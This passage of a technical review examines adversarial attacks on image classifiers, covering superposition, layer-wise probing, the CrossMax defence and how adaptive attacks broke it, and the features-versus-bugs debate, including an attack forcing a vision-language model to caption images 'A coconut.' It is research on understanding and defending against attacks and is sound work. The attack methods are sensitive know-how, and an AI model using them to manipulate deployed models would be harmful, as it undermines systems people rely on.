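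The evidence from a real image network is much less direct. Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition in a ResNet18, so they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and they had to measure superposition by proxy. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, on the activations of an ordinary ImageNet network and three networks adversarially trained with attacks of increasing size. With the same number of features per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, reasoning that a layer with fewer features is easier to reconstruct, and say they have no alternative explanation. But adversarial training might also make a network discard fine detail, so that its activations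 vary along fewer directions. Almost any method would then reconstruct them more accurately, whether or not the feature directions overlapped less.

They also counted active features under attack. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, and PGD raised this to 351. The increase fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering features, and it resembles the spurious activity in Xie and colleagues' maps. However, a one-step attack raised the count only to 128, and the experiment did not compare the attacks with random noise.

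### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

If interference causes the errors, the overlaps between features should predict which inputs an attacker will change. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on a task like the five-class example, in which a linear network compresses the evidence for many classes into fewer activations. The right answer is always the class with the most evidence, so they could recompute it after each attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed while the right answer stayed the same.

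Let Wₑ be the matrix that turns inputs into activations, and let wⱼ and wₖ be the directions along which the network reads the original class j and the target class k. A perturbation δ changes the activations by Wₑδ, so the target's score gains on the original's by

(wₖ − wⱼ) · Wₑδ

For a perturbation of fixed length, this is largest when δ points in the same direction as Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ) (the paper's Proposition 1). In the five-class example, the best way to turn class 1 into class 2 is to change the five inputs in the proportions −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12. The largest changes are to the third and fifth inputs, which are unrelated to either class. The shortest successful perturbation has a length of about 0.037, roughly half the 0.071 needed if each class had its own dimension.

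Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted directions with the perturbations that PGD found. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in ten, and 0.92 with 90 in 30, compared with zero for random directions. But the predicted directions and PGD's perturbations should agree closely in any linear network, with or without superposition, because Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ) is the gradient of the difference between the two scores and PGD follows gradients. Square Attack is a more independent check because it doesn't use gradients, and its similarity was 0.55 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

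Removing the compression is a better test of the cause. When the network had as many activations as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts at any of the budgets they tried. The network then had room to keep every class separate, so an attacker could change its answer only by changing which class really had the most evidence.

They also varied the amount of compression. With two activations, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. More classes also make the task harder, but that can't explain the whole decline, because a network with ten classes and five activations still reached 87.2%.

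The same set-up could explain why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the feature directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks with the same arrangement have the same best attack even if their weights look different. How similar the arrangements are depends on which inputs tend to occur together. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

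The data-shortcut view attributes the transfer of attacks to predictive patterns that several networks have learned. In this toy task, networks trained on independent inputs all learned to use the same predictive evidence, yet their attacks seldom transferred. For attacks to transfer, the networks also had to store that evidence in a similar arrangement.

### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

To test whether this also holds for photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained 12-layer vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and inserted a narrow layer just before the ten class scores. An attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car may also raise the score for "ship" and lower the score for "horse". The researchers predicted these side effects from the overlaps between the class directions, then compared the predictions with how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's score. They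 excluded the original and target classes because an attack affects those by design.

| Activations before the scores | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Clean accuracy | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under PGD, budget 2/255 | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

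As the theory predicts, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.16 as the bottleneck widened. Stevinson and colleagues found the same pattern on three other datasets and in two other architectures, though the drop was often smaller. On CIFAR-100, for example, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.34.

But part of this pattern follows from the geometry of the last layer. Each class score is a dot product between the activations and that class's direction, so moving the activations changes the other classes' scores by amounts that depend on their directions. With only two activations, there are few ways to move from "truck" towards "car", so the side effects are easy to predict. With ten nearly perpendicular class directions, the predicted side effects are close to zero and vary too little to show much correlation. The correlation therefore shows that overlaps determine an attack's side effects,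 but it can't show that the attack needed them to succeed.

The last row of the table is some evidence against the theory. Widening the bottleneck cut the average overlap by about four fifths, yet accuracy under attack hardly changed. Of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, it still classified about 15% correctly under attack with the widest bottleneck, compared with about 20% with the narrowest. Stevinson and colleagues present these figures as evidence that narrow networks aren't fragile merely because they have less capacity. Accuracy on images with everyday corruptions such as blur rose with clean accuracy as the bottleneck widened, while accuracy under attack stayed low. The figures do support that point about capacity, but they also imply that interference between the class directions wasn't the main reason these transformers were vulnerable. Interference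 between features in earlier layers might have been, but the experiment did not measure it.

They acknowledge this limit, concluding that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. They suggest that attacks exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. Superposition might be that weakness in networks short of capacity and a secondary one in others.

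A network may also use overlapping directions without a bottleneck, even when it has room for perpendicular ones. In another experiment, they left the transformer at its full width of 384 and increased its weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

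### What adversarial training does to the features

Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy models, but didn't establish why. Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that the network stops storing features that an attacker can easily reverse. With fewer features to store, their directions can overlap less.

He used the same networks with 100 features and 20 activations, and counted a feature as dropped if the length of its direction had shrunk below 0.01. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four levels of sparsity he tested, and the dropped features tended to have more harmful interference. He then built a dataset with 30 "robust" features, which he multiplied by 6, and 70 "non-robust" ones, which he multiplied by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features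 at every level of sparsity, while ordinary training dropped none at the two sparsest levels.

This would connect the superposition account with the data account of Ilyas and colleagues. The data would determine which features are brittle, and superposition would describe how the network fits them in. But the design of the dataset almost guarantees the result. The attacker's budget was 10% of the average input's length, which is about 1 at the sparser levels, while a non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker could overwhelm any of them. The network also lost little by dropping these features, since a feature 30 times smaller contributes about 900 times less to the squared reconstruction error. Elimadi acknowledges that they only approximate the original definition, which concerns labels, and that his toy models have no labels.

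His explanation also weakens one argument for superposition as a cause. If adversarial training works by dropping brittle features, superposition falls as a by-product of the added robustness. Gorton and Lewis found less superposition in robust networks, but that would then be no evidence that interference had made the ordinary networks fragile. They also changed superposition and measured the effect on vulnerability, which avoids this objection, but this experiment has been done only on toy models.

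In larger networks, adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured it with sparse autoencoders. They calculated the share pᵢ of a layer's total feature activation that belongs to each feature, and from these shares a number of "effective features":

F = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a 70% share and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

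Bereska and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training on the number of effective features depended on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. The number as much as doubled on tasks with two classes but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Very small networks lost features on every task they tried, and large ones gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers but rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. The rise in the deep layers disappeared when they made the network a quarter as wide. They conclude that a network with spare capacity becomes more robust by adding features, while one without it has to drop some.

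This contradicts the simple prediction that a network must give up superposition to become robust. It may still be compatible with the ImageNet results of Gorton and Lewis, because ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, is a much harder task for a ResNet18 than CIFAR-10. Caution is also warranted because F can rise when a network uses the same features more evenly, and because F ignores the angles between features. A network could store more features and still be more robust if they were arranged so that their interference was harder to exploit. The dip in vulnerability for opposite pairs shows that arrangement can matter in this way.

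*Attacking the Representation Manifold* (2026) provides another example of robustness through extra features. It studies networks trained on modular addition, or addition on a clock face, where 9 + 7 gives 4 on a 12-hour clock. Researchers understand unusually well how these networks work: they represent numbers with waves of certain frequencies. Successful PGD attacks concentrated on the frequencies the network used, and attacks restricted to those frequencies worked about as well as unrestricted ones. Attacks also transferred better between networks that used more of the same frequencies. Adversarial training made a network use a broader range of frequencies, whereas in Elimadi's models it made the network drop features. The study supports the general idea that a network's own features determine which attacks work, but it concerns features shared by two networks and doesn't show that directions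 within one network interfere.

### Typical inputs and chosen ones

A network that stores features in superposition can still compute with them reliably, as long as the interference stays small. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked out how many dimensions this takes. In their main example, a layer stores m on-or-off features, each along a random direction, and k of them are on. For every pair of features, a simple threshold unit must detect whether both are on. If the k features are chosen at random, a width proportional to k × log m is enough for all the units to be right with high probability. If an adversary who knows the directions chooses them, the same method needs a width proportional to k² × log m when k is very small compared with m.

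Interference between features mostly cancels when the active features are random, but an adversary can make it add up. Suppose a layer of 10,000 activations stores a million features in random directions, and 100 of them are on. The overlap between two random directions is typically about 0.01 and is as likely to be negative as positive, so 100 randomly chosen features would change the readout of another feature by only about 0.1. An adversary could instead choose the 100 features whose directions best match that feature's. Their overlaps would all be positive and average about 0.04, adding about 4 to the readout, whereas the feature itself would add only 1 if it were on.

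This also fits the weak effect of random noise, and it means that a network can perform well on randomly chosen inputs and still be vulnerable to an attacker. Li and colleagues make this point and give a second example, in which the adversary changes the stored vector directly. When k features are on, the vector's length is about √k, but a push of length around 1 in the right direction can make one of the units wrong. With 100 features on, that push is roughly 10% of the vector's length.

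Both adversaries have more freedom than an attacker who can only adjust pixels slightly. The first chooses which features are present, which can also change the right answers, and the second acts directly on the layer. To do similar damage to the dog photograph, an attacker would have to produce the harmful combination of activations through all the earlier layers, and the theorems do not determine how large a pixel change that would require.

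## Do the middle layers still recognise the original image?

Linear probes can show what an attack does inside a real network without anyone knowing how the network stores its features. Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a dog photograph "car". If the attack corrupts the representation a little more at each layer, probes on the middle layers should already make mistakes. If it works mainly through a path late in the network, probes should keep outputting "dog" until close to the final layer.

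Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, ran this test on ResNet152, a very deep image network. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained version on CIFAR-10, froze it, and trained a linear probe on each layer's activations to predict the label. They then attacked the network's final output with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and applied the probes to the attacked images.

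On clean images, the probes' accuracy rose from layer to layer. On attacked images, it was only slightly lower, except at the very last layers. The probability they gave to the attacker's target class rose only at those last layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan published these results as curves based on 128 attacks, without giving a figure for each layer. Fort's workshop paper *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* (2024) reports the same result for the same kind of network, and suggests that deep networks have more robust internal representations than people had thought.

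This counts against the idea that an ordinary attack gradually erases the original class, at least on CIFAR-10. But the probes test only for the label, so a middle layer could contain many false activations, such as those for whiskers that are not in the picture, and a probe could still read out "dog".

### Robust, or just not attacked?

An attack on the final output follows the gradient of the final loss, so it isn't optimised to change the predictions of probes in the middle layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested whether the middle layers could withstand a direct attack by running 512 attacks against the probe at each of layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53. They then measured the accuracy of the probes at every layer.

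Accuracy at the attacked layer fell to zero each time. So the middle layers are not robust, at least as measured by a linear probe, and the usual attack just doesn't disrupt them. But attacks on early, middle or late layers had little effect on the other two groups.

The weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues may explain this. Suppose a probe's score depends on each of an image's 3,072 numbers with a weight of either +m or −m. An attack on that probe that can change each number by up to 8/255 moves the score by about 96m. If a second probe's weights have unrelated signs, about half of those changes raise its score and half lower it, so it typically moves by only 8/255 × √3,072 × m, or about 1.7m. Two layers can therefore be equally fragile and still fail separately. Neighbouring layers share most of their processing, which would explain why they tend to fail together.

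The attacks on early layers also expose a weakness in the method. A probe's failure on attacked images is the standard evidence for a corrupted representation, but a probe can fail at a layer that still holds the information the network needs. When the probe at layer 10 got every image wrong, the late layers still classified most of them correctly, although everything they receive has passed through layer 10. (A ResNet's skip connections bypass some layers, but the point holds if the probe reads the output of a whole block.) The information must therefore still have been at layer 10, in a form that the rest of the network could use and the probe could not.

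Engstrom and colleagues had used no probes in 2019 when they found the early layers of VGG16 and AlexNet almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Written out, their ratio is

R(f) = average over x of [ max over x′ near x of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ] ÷ average over pairs of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖

where f gives a layer's activations and a low value means a robust layer. The maximum makes this a direct attack on each layer, like the attacks on the probes. A practical test agreed with the ratio. When Engstrom and colleagues used a single layer to copy the style of a picture, early layers of VGG and AlexNet worked and late ones failed, while even the last layer of the robust ResNet gave passable results.

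Early layers can be robust by this ratio even though the early probes on ResNet152 failed completely. The two results come from different networks and use different measures. Suppose two random photographs are 10 apart in some layer and an attack can move one of them by 1. R is then 0.1, which looks safe, but the attack still succeeds if the probe's boundary between "dog" and "car" is only 0.5 away.

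### A vote among the layers

If an attack on the output fools only the last layers, the other layers should be able to outvote them. A plain average of their scores is a poor way to vote, because one fooled layer with a very high score can decide the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a different rule, CrossMax, which has three steps:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score. A layer can then no longer dominate by producing large numbers.
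2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class. This is meant to stop a class from winning because of one extreme score.
3. For each class, take the median across the layers, or the k-th highest score when the layers differ in quality. The class with the highest result wins.

In the following example, an attack has fooled the last of three layers, and step 3 takes the second-highest score. Each cell lists the scores for dog, cat and frog.

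| | Original scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 4, 2, 0 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −2, 0 |
| Late layer | 6, 4, 0 | 0, −2, −6 | 0, −2, −2 |
| Last layer | 1, 12, 0 | −11, 0, −12 | −11, 0, −8 |

Averaging the original scores gives 3.7 for dog and 6 for cat, so the attack succeeds. CrossMax gives 0 for dog and −2 for each of the other two classes, so the answer is still "dog".

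The order of the steps matters. In a test with ten separate networks and a budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack was 22% when step 1 was followed by step 2. It was 4% with neither step or with step 1 alone, and zero with step 2 alone or with the order reversed.

The full defence also changes the input. The network receives four copies of each image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, with random noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255 and reported these accuracies, without any adversarial training:

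| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution network alone | 41% | 25% |
| With a CrossMax vote among its layers | 53% | 46% |
| Three of these voting networks combined | 72% | 48% |

For comparison, they gave 74% and 43% as the best results of adversarially trained networks at the time.

They also tested the vote among layers on its own, with a ResNet152 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. CrossMax kept some accuracy at a budget of 5/255, whereas the last layer alone, or an average of all the layers, had fallen to zero accuracy by about 3/255. So even in the original evaluation, the layers alone gave only modest protection.

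### How the defence broke

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and got 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. The code for the version that scored 72% was not public. They suspected that their figures reflected gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradient does not lead the attack to them. To check, they rebuilt the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. The original evaluation found one only 60% of the time.

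The defence's random changes to the input hid the gradient by making the loss very jagged, and CrossMax hid it too. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had tested for such masking by replacing the k-th highest score with an average, and took the moderate drop in accuracy as a sign that there was none. Zhang and colleagues also replaced CrossMax with an average, but used this easier version to build adversarial examples, averaging the gradient over many random draws. They then refined the examples several times on the real defence.

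In the 2025 revision of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang and colleagues report that these attacks cut accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The first version reported 4% and 1%, which were too low because of a bug. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that each round of the attack started from the previous round's image and could perturb it by up to another 8/255. The total perturbation reached about 31/255 after four rounds and could be as large as 160/255 after 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake.

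With ten classes, 11% is about what guessing would get. The 14% on CIFAR-100 is well above the 1% expected from guessing. In a preliminary test of a stronger version that used all 54 layers, Fort measured more than 20%, which is still less than half the claimed accuracy. Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks changed what people saw. A lecture audience, given a short list of classes, agreed with the network that an attacked image of a house showed a road and one of the sea showed a mountain. If the right answer changed, these images are not adversarial examples, but two images and a short list of options are weak evidence that it did.

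The broken defence does not contradict the probe experiment, which concerned attacks on the output alone. The defence failed because an attacker could fool many layers at once, and the earlier calculation suggests why. If an attacker targets 50 probes with unrelated weights, and shifts each of the 3,072 numbers in the direction that moves most of the scores as intended, each score moves by about 11m. That is far less than the 96m from an attack on one probe, but more than six times the accidental 1.7m, and it may be enough to fool the probes.

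It is harder to tell how much the layers contributed to the failure, because the defence combined them with random noise and several resolutions, and Zhang and colleagues attacked all of these together. Their result doesn't show how well a vote among the layers of an ordinary network would withstand an equally careful attack.

### What a probe's answer is worth

A probe that outputs "dog" at layer 27 may read directions that the later layers hardly use, as in the example with h₁ and h₂. The probe results therefore fit both explanations. The shortcut explanation is that the network recognised the dog and the attack bypassed that recognition, while the corruption explanation is that layer 27 already contained the error, in directions the probe ignores, and later layers amplified it. To decide between them, researchers would have to change the activations along the direction the probe reads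 and check whether the network's output changes accordingly.

The results also depend on the choice of probe. *Adversarially-robust probes for Deep Networks* (2025) describes probes whose parameters come directly from the training data, from attacked versions of it, or from both. Some were significantly more robust than the network, even when the attack targeted the probe. The fall to zero at the attacked layers of ResNet152 may therefore be due as much to the probes as to the layers.

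Doing without probes creates a different problem. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, discuss a measure based on how far an attacker must change two images to give them identical activations. Under this measure, a layer is perfectly robust if it never gives two different images the same activations, because later layers could in principle undo any harm it did. The middle layers of convolutional networks usually have far more activations than the image has pixel values, so the measure is uninformative for them. Wang and Cullina therefore project the activations randomly onto fewer dimensions before applying the measure. The result then depends on how well the layer organises the information as well as on whether the information is present.

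### Where the weakness enters

The probes fail near the end of the network, but retraining experiments suggest that robustness depends most on the early layers. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) retrained parts of VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10. The networks became robust only if the early layers had been trained on adversarial examples, whether in the original training or in the retraining. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow also used partial adversarial training in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* (2022). They found that all layers contributed to robustness, but the earlier ones contributed more.

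These findings are compatible with the probe results. An early layer can pass on a perturbation too weak to change a probe's prediction at that layer, and later layers can then amplify it until the label changes. Adversarially training the early layers would stop the perturbation before it changes the label. On this reading, the title of Fort's workshop paper correctly describes where the wrong label first appears, but the network's weakness does not necessarily lie in the last layer.

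### Evidence from transformers

For transformers, the evidence comes mostly from related tests. The closest is Poupart, Kerboua and colleagues' *Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing*, which probes CLIP's image encoder for simple concepts, such as "yellow" or "sphere", in pictures of fruit and vegetables. When an attack made the model classify a lemon as a tomato, the probe for an oval shape responded less at layer 11 and the probe for a sphere became active. The sphere probe did not respond at layers 0 and 6. When the target was a banana, which is also yellow, the response of the "yellow" probe stayed the same at all three layers.

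Concept probes are more informative than label probes because they show which part of the content changed. Here, only the late layers acquired a property of the target class, which looks like corruption. But the results are preliminary and cover only a few examples, and Poupart, Kerboua and colleagues were not confident that their probes measured the intended concepts.

Islam and colleagues compared ViT-B's activations for clean and adversarial images, looking at both the class token and the vectors for individual image patches. In layers 0 to 2, between 80% and 100% of the patch vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their clean versions, and the large differences appeared in layers 9 to 11. Even late in the network, the running total to which each layer adds its output stayed more similar than the outputs did, so some of the original content may survive there. However, their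 attack imitated another image's representation, so it was bound to change the final layers. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) used similar searches to show that nearly identical medical images can have very different representations.

Yun and colleagues looked for disagreement between layers without determining what any layer contains. They trained small networks, using only ordinary images, to reconstruct the activations of middle layers from the final representation. On attacked images, the reconstruction was often very inaccurate at one or a few layers, as one would expect if the final representation no longer matched the earlier layers. They built a detector based partly on this mismatch, and it also worked on ViT-B/16.

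In *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, Sapenov and Sapenov (2026) measured how unevenly each layer of BERT, a 12-layer text model, responds to small changes in different directions. Attacked texts gave unusually high values at layer 12 but not in layers 1 to 9. This pattern appeared with three families of attack but was absent in a model without fine-tuning. The results are evidence about the last layer's sensitivity, but they don't show whether the middle layers still hold the right content.

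The most recent study found almost the reverse of the ResNet152 result. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked 200 photographs so that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that describes images in words, would output "A coconut." The model's image encoder passes its output to a 28-layer language model. The attack first targeted the encoder alone and then the whole model, with a budget of 16/255. The researchers read the intermediate layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to an earlier layer's activations, and recorded where "coconut" ranked among the 152,064 possible tokens.

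| Change in the rank of "coconut" | Entering the language model | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the attack worked | up 5,724 places | up 3,754 places |
| Resistant images | up 3,619 places | down 1,580 places |

For the resistant images, the encoder's output had moved towards "coconut", but the language model reversed the change at around layers 15 to 18. This fits the results from ResNet152, where attacks on earlier layers often left later ones unharmed.

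Arokiaraj and colleagues write that the language model amplified the false signal in the images on which the attack worked, but by their own figures the gain shrank from 5,724 places to 3,754. They also defined the resistant images by how poorly the attack on the encoder had gone, so the two groups already differed before the language model was involved. In a separate measurement, "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th after the word "A" for all 200 photographs, clean and attacked alike. They interpret this as a fixed property of the model, but it could equally be a measurement error. They describe their layer-by-layer results as correlational because they could not get activation patching to work on this model, so they could not test whether layers 15 to 18 cause the recovery.

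## Do perturbations carry real patterns or the defects of one model?

Probes can find the layer at which a network starts to treat a perturbed dog photograph as a cat, but they don't show whether the perturbation contains anything typical of cats. If it does, the attack used a pattern in the data (a "feature"); otherwise, it exploited a defect of that one network (a "bug").

Researchers can test whether perturbations carry real patterns without looking inside the network. If they do, the attack should transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on the perturbed images, labelled with the attack's target class, should classify ordinary photographs better than chance. Perturbations that exploit a defect of one network should fail both tests. Those made by Ilyas and colleagues passed the training test, but they all came from ordinary PGD, and perturbations from other attacks might not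 pass.

### An attack that spares other networks

Nakkiran set out to build attacks that would fail. He suspected that PGD adds patterns of the target class as a by-product. When it perturbs a dog towards "plane", for example, the gradient may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To prevent this, he trained ten more ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 from new random starting points, and had the attack minimise

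L(f, x, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the ten others, and y is the correct label. The first term falls as f becomes more confident of "plane", and the second rises if the other ten become less confident of "dog". Making the picture bluer would lower the first term but raise the second, so the attack has to find a change that affects f alone.

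He then tested the attacks on a newly trained ResNet18 and repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which every perturbed image gets the label of the next class in the list.

| | Fools the original network | Fools a new network | True labels learned | Shifted labels learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, 8/255 per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
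| PGD, limit on length | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, limit on length | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The 2.5% is below the 10% expected from guessing because the new network learned to recognise the visible animal and gave it the shifted label. The shifted labels also make the perturbations seem to contain slightly less information than they do, because the second term of the loss rewards the attack for adding dog patterns to dog photographs, which have the wrong label in this dataset. Random targets avoid this problem because the original animal is then unrelated to the label. When Crawford and colleagues used Nakkiran's method with random targets, accuracy on true labels fell from 62.0% to 11.3%, so the perturbations contained almost no information about the target class.

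So the same network, with the same perturbation budget, is vulnerable to both kinds of attack on almost every image. Universal perturbations, in which one fixed change fools a network on many images, are one intermediate case. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) repeated the relabelling experiment with them, and a new network learned something useful, but less than from ordinary perturbations.

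Nakkiran also noticed that learnable perturbations could do harm when added to training data. Suppose every CIFAR-10 training image is imperceptibly perturbed towards the next class but keeps its correct label. The 43.7% accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues measured implies, by the symmetry of the labels, that a network trained on these images would label 43.7% of ordinary test images as the previous class, such as cats as birds and dogs as deer. Perturbations that only exploit one network's defects could not cause these errors in a new network.

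### Black and white squares

Nakkiran's second argument uses a dataset with no brittle features. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all black, with pixel values of −1, or all white, with values of +1. Each pixel has random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction added to it, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A linear classifier can separate black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9.

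He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on almost all test images.

The likely reason is that a white image labelled "black" lies among thousands of correctly labelled white images. To fit it, the network's output has to change abruptly over a short distance, which makes the network fragile elsewhere too. The pixel noise matters because without it all white images would be identical and the network could not distinguish the mislabelled ones. Training for only one pass through the data gave a robust classifier, because the network had learned to tell black from white but had not yet memorised the mislabelled images.

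Real datasets also contain wrong labels and odd examples, which *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) proposes as a partial explanation of why accurate classifiers are vulnerable. In one task it describes, a network with the right representation can't fit the noisy labels perfectly, and its best fit is both accurate and robust. With a different representation, a network can fit every noisy label without losing test accuracy. But overfitting can't be the only cause. *Feature Purification* (2020) proves that in certain learning tasks, a network trained on unlimited data, with a penalty on large weights, still has almost no accuracy under small attacks.

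The squares also help to explain why Nakkiran called the 2019 definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. Average brightness is a robust feature of this dataset. A second function could equal average brightness when every pixel is within its normal range, and the negative of average brightness otherwise. The two functions agree on every image in the data, so they are equally useful, but an attacker can flip the sign of the second by pushing a single pixel slightly out of range. So even the squares have a useful, non-robust feature by the formal definition. Any robust feature has a non-robust counterpart like this, so we learn nothing about a dataset from the fact that it has non-robust features. It matters which functions networks actually learn, and only experiments can settle that.

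### The reply

Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had never claimed adversarial examples cannot be bugs. Their main claim requires only that some attacks use predictive patterns. They welcomed the squares as a demonstration of something earlier theory had predicted, and noted that standard networks stay robust on this dataset without label noise or overfitting.

They also argued that Nakkiran's result supports their view. His perturbations hardly transfer between models, and models trained on them learn almost nothing, which fits the earlier trend linking transfer and learning across five architectures.

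The reply is consistent with the original paper, although the words "not bugs" in the paper's title suggested the stronger reading. But it leaves a weaker theory, because if some attacks use patterns in the data and others don't, the theory can't predict which kind a given attack will be. The trend line is also less surprising than it seems, because both tests measure whether other networks respond to the same change.

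An attack that fails to transfer to another model may still exploit real patterns. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the hypothetical example of two models trained on separate parts of the input. Each could rely on patterns that really predict the label, yet an attack on one wouldn't affect the other. The paper also describes data on which two accurate models were each vulnerable to small perturbations, but not to the same ones. Successful transfer is also ambiguous evidence, since it can depend on how similarly two networks arrange their features.

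### How common is each kind?

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many attacks belong to each kind. They trained four extra copies of the network under attack from different random seeds and averaged their outputs. For each successful attack, they then calculated

score = (distance between the average outputs for the clean and attacked image) ÷ (typical distance for two clean images of the two classes)

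The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A score of 1 for a dog perturbed towards "cat" means that the perturbation changes the copies' outputs as much as replacing the dog with a real cat would. A score near 0 means that the attack hardly changes their outputs, which Crawford and colleagues take as the sign of a bug. The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet50 that scored below 0.1.

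| Perturbation budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

When attacks on the ordinary network had the usual budget of 8/255, 99.8% of the successful ones moved the copies by at least a tenth of the typical distance between classes. Crawford and colleagues conclude that weak attacks often exploit bugs, while stronger ones mainly manipulate predictive patterns.

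That is a reasonable description of what PGD adds to an image, but it doesn't show what was needed to cause the error. PGD uses its whole budget to lower the loss and doesn't stop when the label changes. At 3/255, the ordinary network's accuracy had already fallen to 3.7%, so nearly every image could be misclassified, and about 40% of those attacks barely affected the copies. At 8/255, the same attack might change the label through a bug and then add cat patterns. The cut-off of 0.1 is also low, so an attack that scores 0.15 counts as using features even though it affected the copies only slightly.

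The score relies on the assumption that networks trained from different seeds learn the same patterns. All the copies share an architecture and a training procedure, so a weakness that either one produces in every copy would count as a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail for some architectures and datasets, and that the two kinds of attack probably lie on a continuum.

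Still, two other results suggest that the distinction is real. Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used to train the network to attacked images. The network still gave ordinary PGD images the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. It gave images made with Nakkiran's method the attacker's label only 3.9% of the time and the correct label 85.7% of the time. Nakkiran's attacks therefore seem to depend on narrow defects in the network, so a slight change to the image can undo them.

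The other result comes from sharpness-aware training, which keeps the loss low even when the network's weights change slightly. It greatly reduced the share of low-scoring attacks and raised accuracy under attacks of size 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average change per pixel needed to manipulate predictive patterns stayed at 0.013, or about 3/255, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051, or about 13/255. It would be hard to explain why sharpness-aware training helps against one kind of attack and not the other if every attack exploited the same weakness.

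### Patterns that only some training methods use

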